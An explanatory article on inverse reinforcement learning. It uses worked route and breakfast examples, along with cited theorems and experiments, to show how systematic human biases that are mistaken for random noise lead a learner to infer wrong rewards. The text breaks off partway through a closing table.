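# Systematic human biases mistaken for random noise in inverse reinforcement learning

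## Inferring goals from behaviour and what the noise term assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. An algorithm, the learner, observes a person, the demonstrator, making a series of choices and looks for the reward that best explains them. A reward is a number that measures how much the demonstrator wants an outcome or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the algorithm finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. Stuart Russell named IRL in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set IRL beside two older traditions with the same aim, one in control theory that began with Rudolf Kalman in 1964 and one in econometrics from the 1980s. Engineers use IRL when the reward is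 hard to write down, as it is for a robot that has to clean a table.

People do not always act in the way that best serves their goals, so a practical IRL method has to model their errors, usually as random noise. But many human errors are systematic biases, which push choices in the same direction each time. For example, people overweight the near future, misjudge how their actions work, and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A learner that mistakes these biases for noise can infer the wrong goals.

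### A walk to the office

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, transition probabilities (the chance that an action leads to each possible next state), a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

Suppose a woman walking to work comes to a fork. She can reach the office in two steps by the lane or three through the park. Each step gives her a reward of −1, arriving gives her 10, and her discount factor is 0.9. The first step into the park gives her an extra reward $w$. The learner is given everything here except $w$.

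The value of an action, written $Q$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, provided she chooses well from there on. This is the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $P$ the transition probability. We solve it backwards from the last step, which is worth −1 + 10 = 9. At the fork, the lane is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and the same calculation for the park gives 5.39 + $w$. A perfect chooser takes the park if $w$ is above 1.71 and the lane if it is below.

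IRL infers $w$ from the walks. If she goes through the park every morning, a learner that assumes she always chooses perfectly can conclude only that $w$ is at least 1.71, so 2 and 200 fit equally well. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem underconstrained for this reason. If she goes through the park on eight mornings out of ten, no value of $w$ fits except 1.71, where the routes tie exactly. Adding noise to the model deals with both difficulties.

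### The noisy-rational model

The noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The left side is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply choices follow value. At $\beta = 0$ choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows the person becomes more likely to choose the best action. With two options, only the difference in their values matters. If the park gives our walker nothing extra and $\beta = 1$, she still goes through the park on about 15% of mornings.

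The same curve appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's choices between two answers. In the standard formula, the two answers take the place of the walker's two paths, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

Someone who chooses noisily today will presumably choose noisily tomorrow, and the value of a future state ought to reflect that. The usual way is to replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a soft maximum, which gives the soft Bellman equation:

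$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$$

At the fork, with $\beta$ = 1 and $w$ = 0, this comes to 7.27, where the ordinary maximum is 7.1.

The learner can now score any candidate reward by the probability it gives to the observed choices. Writing $\theta$ for the unknown numbers in the reward (in the example, just $w$), the learner maximises the log-likelihood

$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

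In practice, the learner guesses $\theta$, solves the soft Bellman equation, compares the resulting behaviour with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts $\theta$. Gleave and Toyer show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner should adjust the weights in the direction of the difference between how often each feature occurs in the data and how often the model produces it. A guess of $w$ = 0 yields about 1.5 park walks in ten, but she made eight, so the learner raises $w$ until the model also yields eight, at $w$ = 3.10. The proportion of park walks therefore gives information about the size of $w$ that a perfect chooser's behaviour would not.

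That figure assumes $\beta$ = 1. A learner that assumed $\beta$ = 2 would infer 2.40 from the same ten mornings. A wrong $\beta$ often matters very little. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour in the soft model depends on the reward only through the product of reward and $\beta$, so a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best plan. The error matters more in the walk example, because the learner took the penalty for each step and the reward for arriving as known, so the whole error goes into its estimate of $w$. Still, a wrong $\beta$ is a mild fault, and deviations that do not behave like noise at any level of $\beta$ cause more serious problems.

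### Error, or a preference nobody else can see

IRL researchers mostly interpret the noise as the demonstrator's error. Gleave and Toyer derive the model from a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, which they value because it lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as "random mistakes". The error interpretation is more literal in Bayesian IRL, which keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. It computes $Q$ with the ordinary maximum and applies the exponential rule only when the demonstrator chooses an action, so the demonstrator knows the best action but sometimes fails to take it.

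Econometricians instead treat the noise term as a part of each action's reward that the decision-maker observes and the analyst does not. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Records of such decisions contain cases that look identical but end differently. The econometric explanation is that the decision-maker saw something the records left out, such as a rattle. He always picks the best action, and his choices look random only because the analyst lacks that information.

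The two readings lead to the same formula. If the hidden terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, then the exponential rule above gives the exact probability that an action comes out best, with $\beta$ as the inverse of the hidden terms' scale. The soft Bellman equation follows too. Rawat and Rust conclude that this econometric model, known as dynamic discrete choice, is mathematically almost the same as the entropy-based form of IRL that Gleave and Toyer describe. Bayesian IRL shares the choice rule but keeps the ordinary $Q$. On the econometric reading, the gap between 7.27 and 7.1 is what the walker gains from being free to take the park on mornings when it happens to appeal.

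Because the two readings give the same equations, choices alone cannot show which is right, but they imply different practical advice. If a park morning is a mistake, it left her 1.71 worse off, and a helpful assistant would steer her to the lane. If she had a private reason that morning, the assistant should leave her alone. A systematic bias fits neither reading, because a short-sighted person does not err at random or have a new private reason every day.

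### A slip of the hand and a habit

The formula carries two assumptions about deviations from the best action, and biases tend to break both.

The Boltzmann model makes large errors rarer than small ones. With $\beta$ = 1, an action that is worse by 1.71 is about 5.5 times less likely than the best one, and an action that is worse by 5 is about 148 times less likely. This requires the demonstrator to know, in some sense, how much worse each action is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises the model as an account of limited human reasoning because a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would need a perfect estimate of the value of every action. The model places all error in the step from knowing those values to choosing an action. But a person who is wrong about where the lane leads can make a large error as easily as a small one.

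The formula also assumes that errors are independent from one choice to the next. This is reasonable for lapses of attention. If the walker drifts into the park because she is looking at her phone, that doesn't affect which way she goes tomorrow. But a habit repeats the same error from day to day. Perhaps workmen had dug up the lane in her first week, so she went through the park and never checked whether the lane had reopened.

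Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use a similar commute to show how the noisy-rational model handles a habit. A person can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the best, but the person takes A four days in a row. With the reward known and fixed, the model still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it assumes that past actions carry no information about the next one once the current state is known. But people repeat themselves, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited capacity to compute. In some environments, Laidlaw and Dragan found that the model predicted people no better than a random baseline. Their alternative assumes that the person draws a whole policy, a rule that covers every state, with probability exponential in its expected return, so four days of A make a fifth likely.

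They held the reward fixed. When the learner has to infer the reward, the independence assumption causes a different problem. The likelihood has one factor for each choice, so ten mornings of habit count as ten separate decisions in favour of the park, although the walker made only one.

Researchers seem to have assumed independence because it simplifies computation, not because people behave that way. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and "driven by computational considerations", and note that methods that let the hidden terms persist over time exist but remain burdensome. For human feedback, Horter and colleagues argue that a single fixed $\beta$ treats departures from the reward as uniform random noise and so cannot account for bias.

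In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) were early to warn that a learner may infer people's preferences incorrectly if it models their systematic deviations as unstructured error. They give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well without identifying what the person values.

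### Where each bias enters the Bellman equation

In this literature, a planner is the mapping from a person's reward to their behaviour, biases included. The noisy-rational model is one planner among many. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, built a family of others by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Their list has no separate entry for attitudes to risk. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, model these attitudes by replacing the average over uncertain outcomes with a risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The plain average is the risk-neutral case.

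| Part of the equation | What alters it | How it could send the walker through the park |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Random noise | She knows the lane is better and drifts into the park anyway |
| Discount factor | Myopia | The pleasant first step counts in full, the later arrival hardly at all |
| Transition probabilities | False beliefs, such as undue optimism or an illusion of control | She thinks the lane is usually flooded |
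| Reward | Loss aversion | A splash from a car in the lane weighs more than an equal pleasure |
| Average over outcomes | Attitude to risk | The lane has a level crossing that very occasionally means a long wait |
| Sum of present and future reward | Neglect of duration | She judges a route by its best moment and ignores the extra step |

All six rows can produce the same walk, and so can a walker with no bias and a large $w$. A learner that uses the noisy-rational model can adjust only the reward and perhaps $\beta$, so it has to account for the effects of the other rows by changing one of those two.

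The rows can overlap. Singh and colleagues use a class of risk measures that are mathematically equivalent to taking the worst average over a set of distorted probabilities, so in a given choice, a cautious walker with accurate beliefs can act exactly like a risk-neutral walker with pessimistic beliefs. Some biases also can't be described by changing a single number. Hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones, also raises the question of whether people foresee their own changes of mind, and Evans and colleagues' model distinguishes between people who do and people who don't.

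### Route planning in Google Maps

IRL has worked at scale despite these problems. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a Google team inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million recorded trips, using a road network with 200 million states and a reward with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust still describe it as the largest published real-world application of IRL. The team counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the traveller's actual route exactly. Compared with a baseline of predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties, accuracy rose by a relative 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. The worldwide driving model matched about 50% of trips, compared with about 43% for the baseline.

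Those figures measure agreement with what people did, not with what they wanted. The team removed as many noisy and suboptimal trips as it could, but still expects the system to have learned some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

A learned reward can compensate for an error elsewhere in the model, as it did for one road in Nottingham. The map data wrongly listed the road as private property because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the learning algorithm assigned a large positive reward to the gated stretch, although drivers presumably did not value the gate itself. This improved the suggested routes because the error was in the map. If the error had been in the drivers' judgement, the same adjustment would have recorded their mistake as a preference.

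## How a steady bias becomes a wrong inferred reward

Nobody can check what a driver wanted the way anyone could check the gate in Nottingham, so it is hard to tell how far an inferred reward is from what a real person wants. A simulated person is easier to study because the researcher sets her reward.

### Two places for breakfast

Suppose the walker wants breakfast. A stall outside her door sells rolls, and a roll is worth 1 to her. A café serves a proper breakfast, worth 3. The café is three streets from her home, and each street counts as one step of delay. Some mornings she sets out from her sister's flat, which also has a stall at the door but is one street from the café.

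The evening before, she discounts the café's value by a factor of 0.95 per street. In the morning she is hungry and discounts it by a factor of 0.5. This is myopia, because she gives near rewards more weight than she does when planning ahead. Her choices are also a little noisy, with $\beta$ = 2.

From home, the café is worth 0.5³ × 3 = 0.375 to her in the morning, against 1 for the roll. The noisy-rational formula gives the probability that she walks to the café:

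$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2\,(0.375-1))} \approx 0.22$$

From her sister's flat, the café is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and she goes there 73% of the time. By her evening view, the café should be the clear choice from both places, with values of 2.57 and 2.85.

Now a learner watches her. It knows that the roll is worth 1 and that $\beta$ is 2, and it has to find the café's reward, $R$. Its one mistake is to assume that she discounts by 0.95 in the morning too. From the mornings at home, it looks for the $R$ that makes 0.95³ × $R$ equal to 0.375, and finds 0.44. From the mornings at her sister's, it solves 0.95 × $R$ = 1.5 and finds 1.58. For a café $k$ streets away, the general result is

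$$\hat{R} = 3 \left(\frac{0.5}{0.95}\right)^k$$

The learner mistakes her impatience for a lack of interest in the café, so the further away the café is, the less she seems to like it. The estimate from home even ranks the proper breakfast below the roll.

### A perfect fit

The two estimates contradict each other, which might warn the learner that something is wrong. If it pools equal numbers of both kinds of morning and keeps $\beta$ at 2, the best single reward is 1.08, and the fit is poor. But many learners estimate $\beta$ as well, and then the warning disappears. There are two frequencies to match and two numbers to adjust:

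$$\beta\,(0.857R - 1) = -1.25, \qquad \beta\,(0.95R - 1) = 1$$

The solution is $R$ = 1.10 and $\beta$ ≈ 22.

| | Café three streets away | Café one street away |
|---|---|---|
| How often she goes to the café | 22% | 73% |
| Reward inferred from this choice alone, $\beta$ = 2 | 0.44 | 1.58 |
| Prediction from both choices, $\beta$ = 2 ($R$ = 1.08) | 46% | 51% |
| Prediction from both choices, $\beta$ free ($R$ = 1.10) | 22% | 73% |

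In the fitted model, the café is worth slightly less than the roll when she starts from home (0.94) and slightly more when she starts from her sister's (1.05). The very high $\beta$ turns these small differences into the observed frequencies. The model therefore represents her as an extremely precise chooser who barely minds which breakfast she gets, when in fact she is hungry and much prefers the café.

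The mistake matters once something acts on the inferred reward. Suppose a helper orders breakfast for her, using $R$ = 1.10 and the sensible discount factor of 0.95. When choosing from home, it always picks the roll, which is worth 1 by her evening preferences, while the café is worth 2.57. She would average 1.35 on her own, because she reaches the café on 22% of mornings. The helper does worse because it removes the noise in her choices but keeps the bias. With the true reward of 3, it would send her to a café up to 21 streets away. With 1.10, it will send her no more than one street, which is also as far as she thinks worth walking when she is hungry.

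All this assumes that her evening view is the one that counts. If she really cares that little about anything three streets away, the roll is the right thing to order. We cannot tell from her breakfast choices whether she does.

The fit is exact partly because there are only two distances. From two streets away, she would choose the café 38% of the time, but the fitted model predicts 46%. A careful analyst with enough such data could notice the gap, but there is no reason to look for it while the model's predictions are correct.

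In an essay by Steinhardt and Evans, the noise term hides the problem in another way. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working on it has a reward of −1, finishing has a positive reward that the learner must infer, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A perfect planner would therefore write the paper on the first day or never. Alice puts it off until the last day, as people do with things they care about. The learner models her as a perfect planner apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she writes the paper on the ninth day, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility of hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a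 high probability to her not caring about the paper.

Steinhardt and Evans also explain why accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model has inferred the right goal. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that has her goal right but makes small mistakes about how she pursues it could easily predict less accurately. A learner judged on prediction would then select the first model.

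### What more data converges to

Recording more mornings reduces the sampling error but does not correct the estimate, which converges to the wrong value.

As the number of choices $n$ grows, the average log-likelihood of a candidate reward $\theta$ approaches a fixed value:

$$\frac{1}{n}\log L(\theta) \;\to\; \sum_x m(x)\log p_\theta(x) \;=\; -H(m) - \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Here $m(x)$ is how often the demonstrator makes choice $x$, and $p_\theta(x)$ is how often the learner's model predicts she will. The entropy $H(m)$ measures how unpredictable her behaviour is and does not depend on $\theta$. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit data drawn from the true ones, and is zero only when the two agree. The learner maximises the left side, so with enough data it picks a reward with the smallest KL divergence.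 That reward reproduces her behaviour exactly if any reward can. The formula compares her behaviour with the model's predictions and does not include her actual reward.

This is true of maximum likelihood in general. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits the proof to Huber in 1967 and White in 1982. Statisticians call the limit of the estimate the pseudo-true value, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification".

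After 100 mornings of each kind, the learner with $\beta$ fixed at 2 would typically estimate a café reward of 1.08, give or take 0.15. After 10,000 of each, it would estimate 1.08, give or take 0.015. The true value of 3 is outside both ranges, and the extra data reduce the uncertainty without correcting the estimate.

The wrong value the learner settles on also depends on where she was observed. If nine in ten of the observed mornings start from home, it converges to 0.60. If nine in ten start from her sister's, it converges to 1.47. She is the same in both cases, and only the mix of starting points differs.

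Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for IRL with the soft model and rewards that are weighted sums of features. They bound the KL divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the learned behaviour by two terms. The first falls in proportion to $1/n$. The second does not depend on $n$ and is the divergence that remains at the best reward in the learner's set. Their reward estimate approaches that best reward at the same fast rate whether or not the model is right, but the best reward is the demonstrator's own only when the model is right.

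The same thing happens when the learner has a wrong picture of events. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) simulated a demonstrator whose comparisons followed the noisy-rational model exactly and a learner that worked from slightly wrong descriptions of what was being compared. More comparisons reduced the statistical error but not the error caused by the wrong descriptions.

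A small bias does not always ruin the estimate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives conditions under which the expected error is at most proportional to the size of the bias. But the walker's bias is large, since 0.5 is far from 0.95.

### Why a wrong noise level does less harm

A learner can also be wrong about $\beta$ alone, and more data does not correct that either. But if the demonstrator is soft-optimal, meaning she follows the soft Bellman equation exactly, the mistake only multiplies the inferred rewards by the ratio of her true $\beta$ to the assumed one.

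Suppose the walker is not hungry one day and discounts by 0.95, with $\beta$ = 2, and the learner infers the rewards for both the roll and the café. If it wrongly assumes $\beta$ = 4, it infers rewards of 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 3. The café's reward is still three times the roll's, so a helper using the inferred rewards would order the same breakfast.

For the hungry walker, the same learner infers that the café is worth 1.10 rolls, whatever $\beta$ it assumes. Changing $\beta$ scales both rewards by the same factor, so it cannot restore the ratio of three to one. Her short-sightedness reduces only the café's value, to 15% of its value in the evening view when she is three streets away and to 53% when she is one street away.

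An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out conditions on the rescaling result. The learner must be free to consider the rescaled reward, which a cap on the size of rewards can prevent. If the learned policy is itself meant to be random to a chosen degree, it will copy the demonstrator's level of randomness instead. The appendix shows that the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the relative error in $\beta$. Its wider analysis of imperfect demonstrators requires that a single reward, close to the true one, explain their behaviour in every environment. The hungry walker does not meet this requirement, because no single pair of rewards fits her choices from one, two and three streets away. Even for demonstrators who do meet it, the learned reward inherits their shortfall, and "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

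The same distinction between even and uneven distortions applies when people compare two answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models people whose limited attention weakens the effect of a real difference in quality on their choices. If it weakens this effect by the same factor in every comparison, the inferred rewards are a rescaled copy of the true ones, but if some differences are harder to notice than others, the inferred rewards can rank the answers incorrectly.

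Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People notice the difference between B and C easily and the other differences poorly. They choose A over B about 60% of the time, A over C about 60%, and B over C about 88%. The majority is right in every pair, so counting the votes in each pair would give the correct order. But the standard model has to give each answer a single score. B's big win over C raises B's score, while A's narrow win over C keeps A's low. Even with unlimited data, divided equally among the three pairs, the model ranks B above A.

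### Simulated demonstrators who are worse than no data

The breakfast example has one unknown reward and two situations. Chan and colleagues used their family of altered Bellman equations to test whether the problem persists in larger examples.

The researchers simulated all their demonstrators. They could not have assigned a bias to a human volunteer, and real people show several biases at once. Scoring the learner would also require an independent record of what the volunteer really wants, and there isn't one. Asking people doesn't provide one, because their answers may be biased too.

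The first test used 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each carried one of four possible reward values, which made 64 candidate rewards. A simulated demonstrator with a known bias and a known reward produced records of up to 30 actions. The learner computed the exact probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule, so any failure came from its model of the demonstrator and not from an approximate calculation. The score was the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that started with 64 equally likely candidates and ignored the data would score about 4.16.

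Chan and colleagues compared a learner that knew the demonstrator's bias with one that assumed noisy rationality at $\beta$ = 10. The noisy-rational learner did far worse. This gap was much larger than the differences in performance between biases when the learner modelled them correctly. In some cases the noisy-rational learner did worse than if it had kept its prior, the probabilities it held before seeing any behaviour.

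The breakfast example shows how a learner can do worse by looking at evidence than by ignoring it. Suppose the café is worth 3, and the learner starts with even odds on 3 and 0.5. It then watches the walker set out from home on ten mornings, going to the café on two and the stall on eight. The learner models the walker as an unhurried chooser with $\beta$ = 2, who would go to the café 96% of the time if it were worth 3. Each stall morning therefore counts about 18 to 1 against the true value, and each café morning only about 4 to 1 in its favour. Multiplying these together, the learner ends up at roughly 800 million to one against the true value. Its log loss is 20.5, compared with 0.69 if it had ignored the evidence.

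Log loss penalizes this kind of misplaced certainty very heavily, so a bad score does not by itself show how much harm a helper would do. The learner in Chan and colleagues' tests also had to keep $\beta$ at 10. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that fitting $\beta$ to the data improves the inferred reward even for people with systematic biases. A learner that could use a low $\beta$ would at least have been less confident. Each simulated bias is also a single change to one equation, and some of the changes are extreme. The experiments show that the noisy-rational assumption can do worse than nothing, but not how often it does so with real people.

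The second test was a simulated motorway merge. The demonstrator's car had to move into the right-hand lane, between or around two slower cars, while staying close to a target speed. The four candidate rewards differed only in how much weight they gave to that speed. The driver planned a few steps ahead, took the first step and then planned again. Its bias was a short planning horizon. A driver that looked seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four rewards. With a horizon of three or five steps and enough weight on speed, it left the road to overtake the car in front. Here too, assuming noisy rationality greatly harmed the inference. A learner that assumes the longer horizon has no good explanation for a driver leaving the road, because none of the four rewards would lead a driver with that horizon to do so.

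Their clearest example is a walker on a five-by-five grid of ice. Some squares are holes, which give a reward of −10, and two squares hold rewards between 0 and 4, one near the top and one near the bottom. The ice is slippery, so one move in five goes off to the side. The walker is myopic and counts only what she can reach within four moves. From her starting square she can reach the bottom reward but not the top one, so she heads for the bottom. The learner assumes she is noisy-rational. A noisy-rational walker would take that path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so the learner infers that it isn't. But the top reward played no part in her decision, and she would have walked the same way whether it was 0 or 4.

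## How large the error in the inferred reward can be

The hungry walker's bias is strong, and so are some of the biases Chan and colleagues simulated. A better model of people would have smaller errors, but no model of a person will ever be perfect, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. If they cause only small errors in the reward, every improvement in the model helps, but if they can cause large ones, a nearly correct model might be as misleading as a crude one.

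Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan took up this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and proved a theorem in each direction. They measure the model's mistake by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the behaviour that the model predicts for someone with her true reward. In a single state, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a) \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

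where $\pi^*(a)$ is the true probability of action $a$ and $\tilde\pi(a)$ is the model's. When the hungry walker starts from home, she goes to the café on 22% of mornings. A model with the right reward of 3 but a discount factor of 0.95 predicts 96%. The divergence is 1.96, which means that the model typically understates the probability of what she does by a factor of about seven.

### A quirk too small to notice

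The negative theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any dataset, assumed model and tolerance, however small, there is a possible demonstrator whose choices stay within that tolerance of the model in every state, whatever her reward. The recorded actions are her most likely ones, yet the squared error in the reward inferred for her is more than half the largest possible.

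Hong and colleagues construct this demonstrator by picking a reward far from the one the learner will infer. She follows the model exactly under any other reward. Under the chosen one, she is strongly drawn to the actions in the dataset, but only within a very small interval around each. These intervals are so narrow that her overall behaviour barely changes, which keeps the divergence tiny.

One worked example amounts to a dimmer switch with settings from 0 to 1. Most people choose noisily around the brightness they want. But people who want the room almost completely dark have a bias that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny interval at fully on. If that interval is a trillionth of the dial wide, such a person lands in it less than once in a thousand tries. When the learner sees one choice, at fully on, it infers that the person likes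 bright rooms.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded data. It is also questionable to call the recorded action likely, because although it has the highest probability density, the demonstrator hardly ever takes it, and a second recording of the same person would almost certainly not include it. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every conceivable demonstrator, but it gives little reason to expect such errors with real demonstrators.

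### When small mistakes stay small

The positive theorem limits the expected squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and the average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. The theorem requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward, which means that its curve, plotted against the reward, must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$.

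With unlimited data, the learner picks the reward with the smallest divergence. Divergence is never negative, so this reward can fit better than the true reward by at most the divergence at the true reward. The log-likelihood peaks at the inferred reward. If it curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$, it is at least $cd^2/2$ lower at the true reward, a distance $d$ away. So $cd^2/2$ is at most the divergence at the true reward, which is the bound. This argument needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, although Hong and colleagues also impose it on the demonstrator.

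The condition rules out flat stretches, where the model predicts the same behaviour for different rewards. Even the noisy-rational model flattens out once the café is so good that the walker would nearly always go there, because improving the café further hardly changes the prediction. So $c$ is above zero only if the learner limits how large the reward can be.

The condition also rules out an action that loses favour as a reward grows and then regains it. A sensible demonstrator can break this requirement, although it seems mild because someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up leads to the better of two prizes, worth $\theta$ and $10 - \theta$. Going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

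The condition holds for the walker, but the bound is weak. Suppose the café's value is known to be between 0 and 3. Then $c$ is about 0.12 for mornings at home, and with a divergence of 1.96 the bound allows an error of up to 5.8. The actual error is 2.56, and the known range already limits it to 3.

### Bounds for myopia and false beliefs

Two corollaries limit the divergence for particular biases in the soft model. If the learner assumes a discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ and the demonstrator uses $\gamma^*$, then

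$$\text{average KL} \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.95 and a true one of 0.9, the limit is 80. A divergence of 80 would mean that the model typically understated the probability of her choices by a factor of more than $10^{34}$. No realistic mistake comes near that, so the bound guarantees nothing in practice. To bring it down to 1, her true discount factor would have to be at least 0.9497. The actual divergence can be far smaller. If the walker discounted by 0.9 instead of 0.5, her divergence from the 0.95 model at home would be about 0.02.

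The corollary for false beliefs about what actions do has the same form, with a limit of $2|A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest difference between the believed and assumed transition probabilities, summed over next states. In the same setting, the limit is 64 if the person believes the chance of slipping is 29% and the model assumes 30%.

In the corollaries, Hong and colleagues bound the squared error, so the bound on the error itself shrinks with the square root of the mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics. Halving that bound takes a model about four times as accurate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* derives a similar rate for learning from comparisons, in which the part of the error bound that more data cannot remove shrinks with the square root of the error in the learner's picture of events.

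### Grids and a moon landing

Since the bounds are so loose, Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of what to expect. On three small grids, a demonstrator could head past lava for a goal with a reward of 3 or stop at a waypoint with a reward of 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner was given everything except the goal's reward, and the researchers gradually increased the demonstrator's bias. Demonstrators who underestimated the chance of slipping went for the goal even when the waypoint was close and safe, while myopic ones settled for the waypoint. With both biases, small divergences produced small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

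The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated pilots misjudged how far a burst of power would push the craft sideways, and others had stopped training early.

The researchers then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy on these recordings to imitate the players, and treated it as the true demonstrator. They gave the learner a series of models, each a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal pilot. The error in the inferred position fell as the share of the human policy increased.

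This evidence is useful because the researchers chose the pad's position, so they knew the right answer. But the learner had only one number to infer, and its models improved along a straight line that ended at the exact truth. Someone modeling real people has no such line to follow. If two biases partly cancel, correcting one can make the inferred reward less accurate. Merging ten players into one policy also hides any differences between them.

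### Which mistakes leave the best plan intact

An error in the inferred reward matters only if it changes what a helper would do. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare rewards by the decisions they lead to. Their lenient standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and their strict standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They assume unlimited data and a learner whose inferred reward reproduces the observed behaviour exactly.

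For the Boltzmann model with the ordinary $Q$, the lenient standard is fairly easy to meet. The inferred reward has the right best policies as long as the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best action most often in every state. Her errors do not have to follow the exponential curve, so even a systematic bias is harmless by this standard if it never makes a worse action the most common one.

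The walker's breakfasts fit this result. When she starts from her sister's flat, she usually goes to the café. The reward inferred from those mornings is too low, but it would still lead a helper to order from the café. When she starts from home, she usually stops at the stall, so a helper that learned from those mornings would order the roll.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* reaches a related conclusion about people who are still learning a task. If we assume only that their average shortfall from the best policy fades over time (the "no regret" condition), their behaviour reveals the preferred action in each state but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. That is enough to find the best plan in the same environment, but not to choose among second-best options.

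Skalse and Abate prove that, on the strict standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong $\beta$, and the soft model only to a wrong noise level. The lenient result does not extend to the soft model, because a soft-optimal demonstrator can take an inferior action quite often. Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities on either standard.

| What the model gets wrong | Same best policies? | Same order of all policies? |
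|---|---|---|
| Only the noise level | Yes | Yes |
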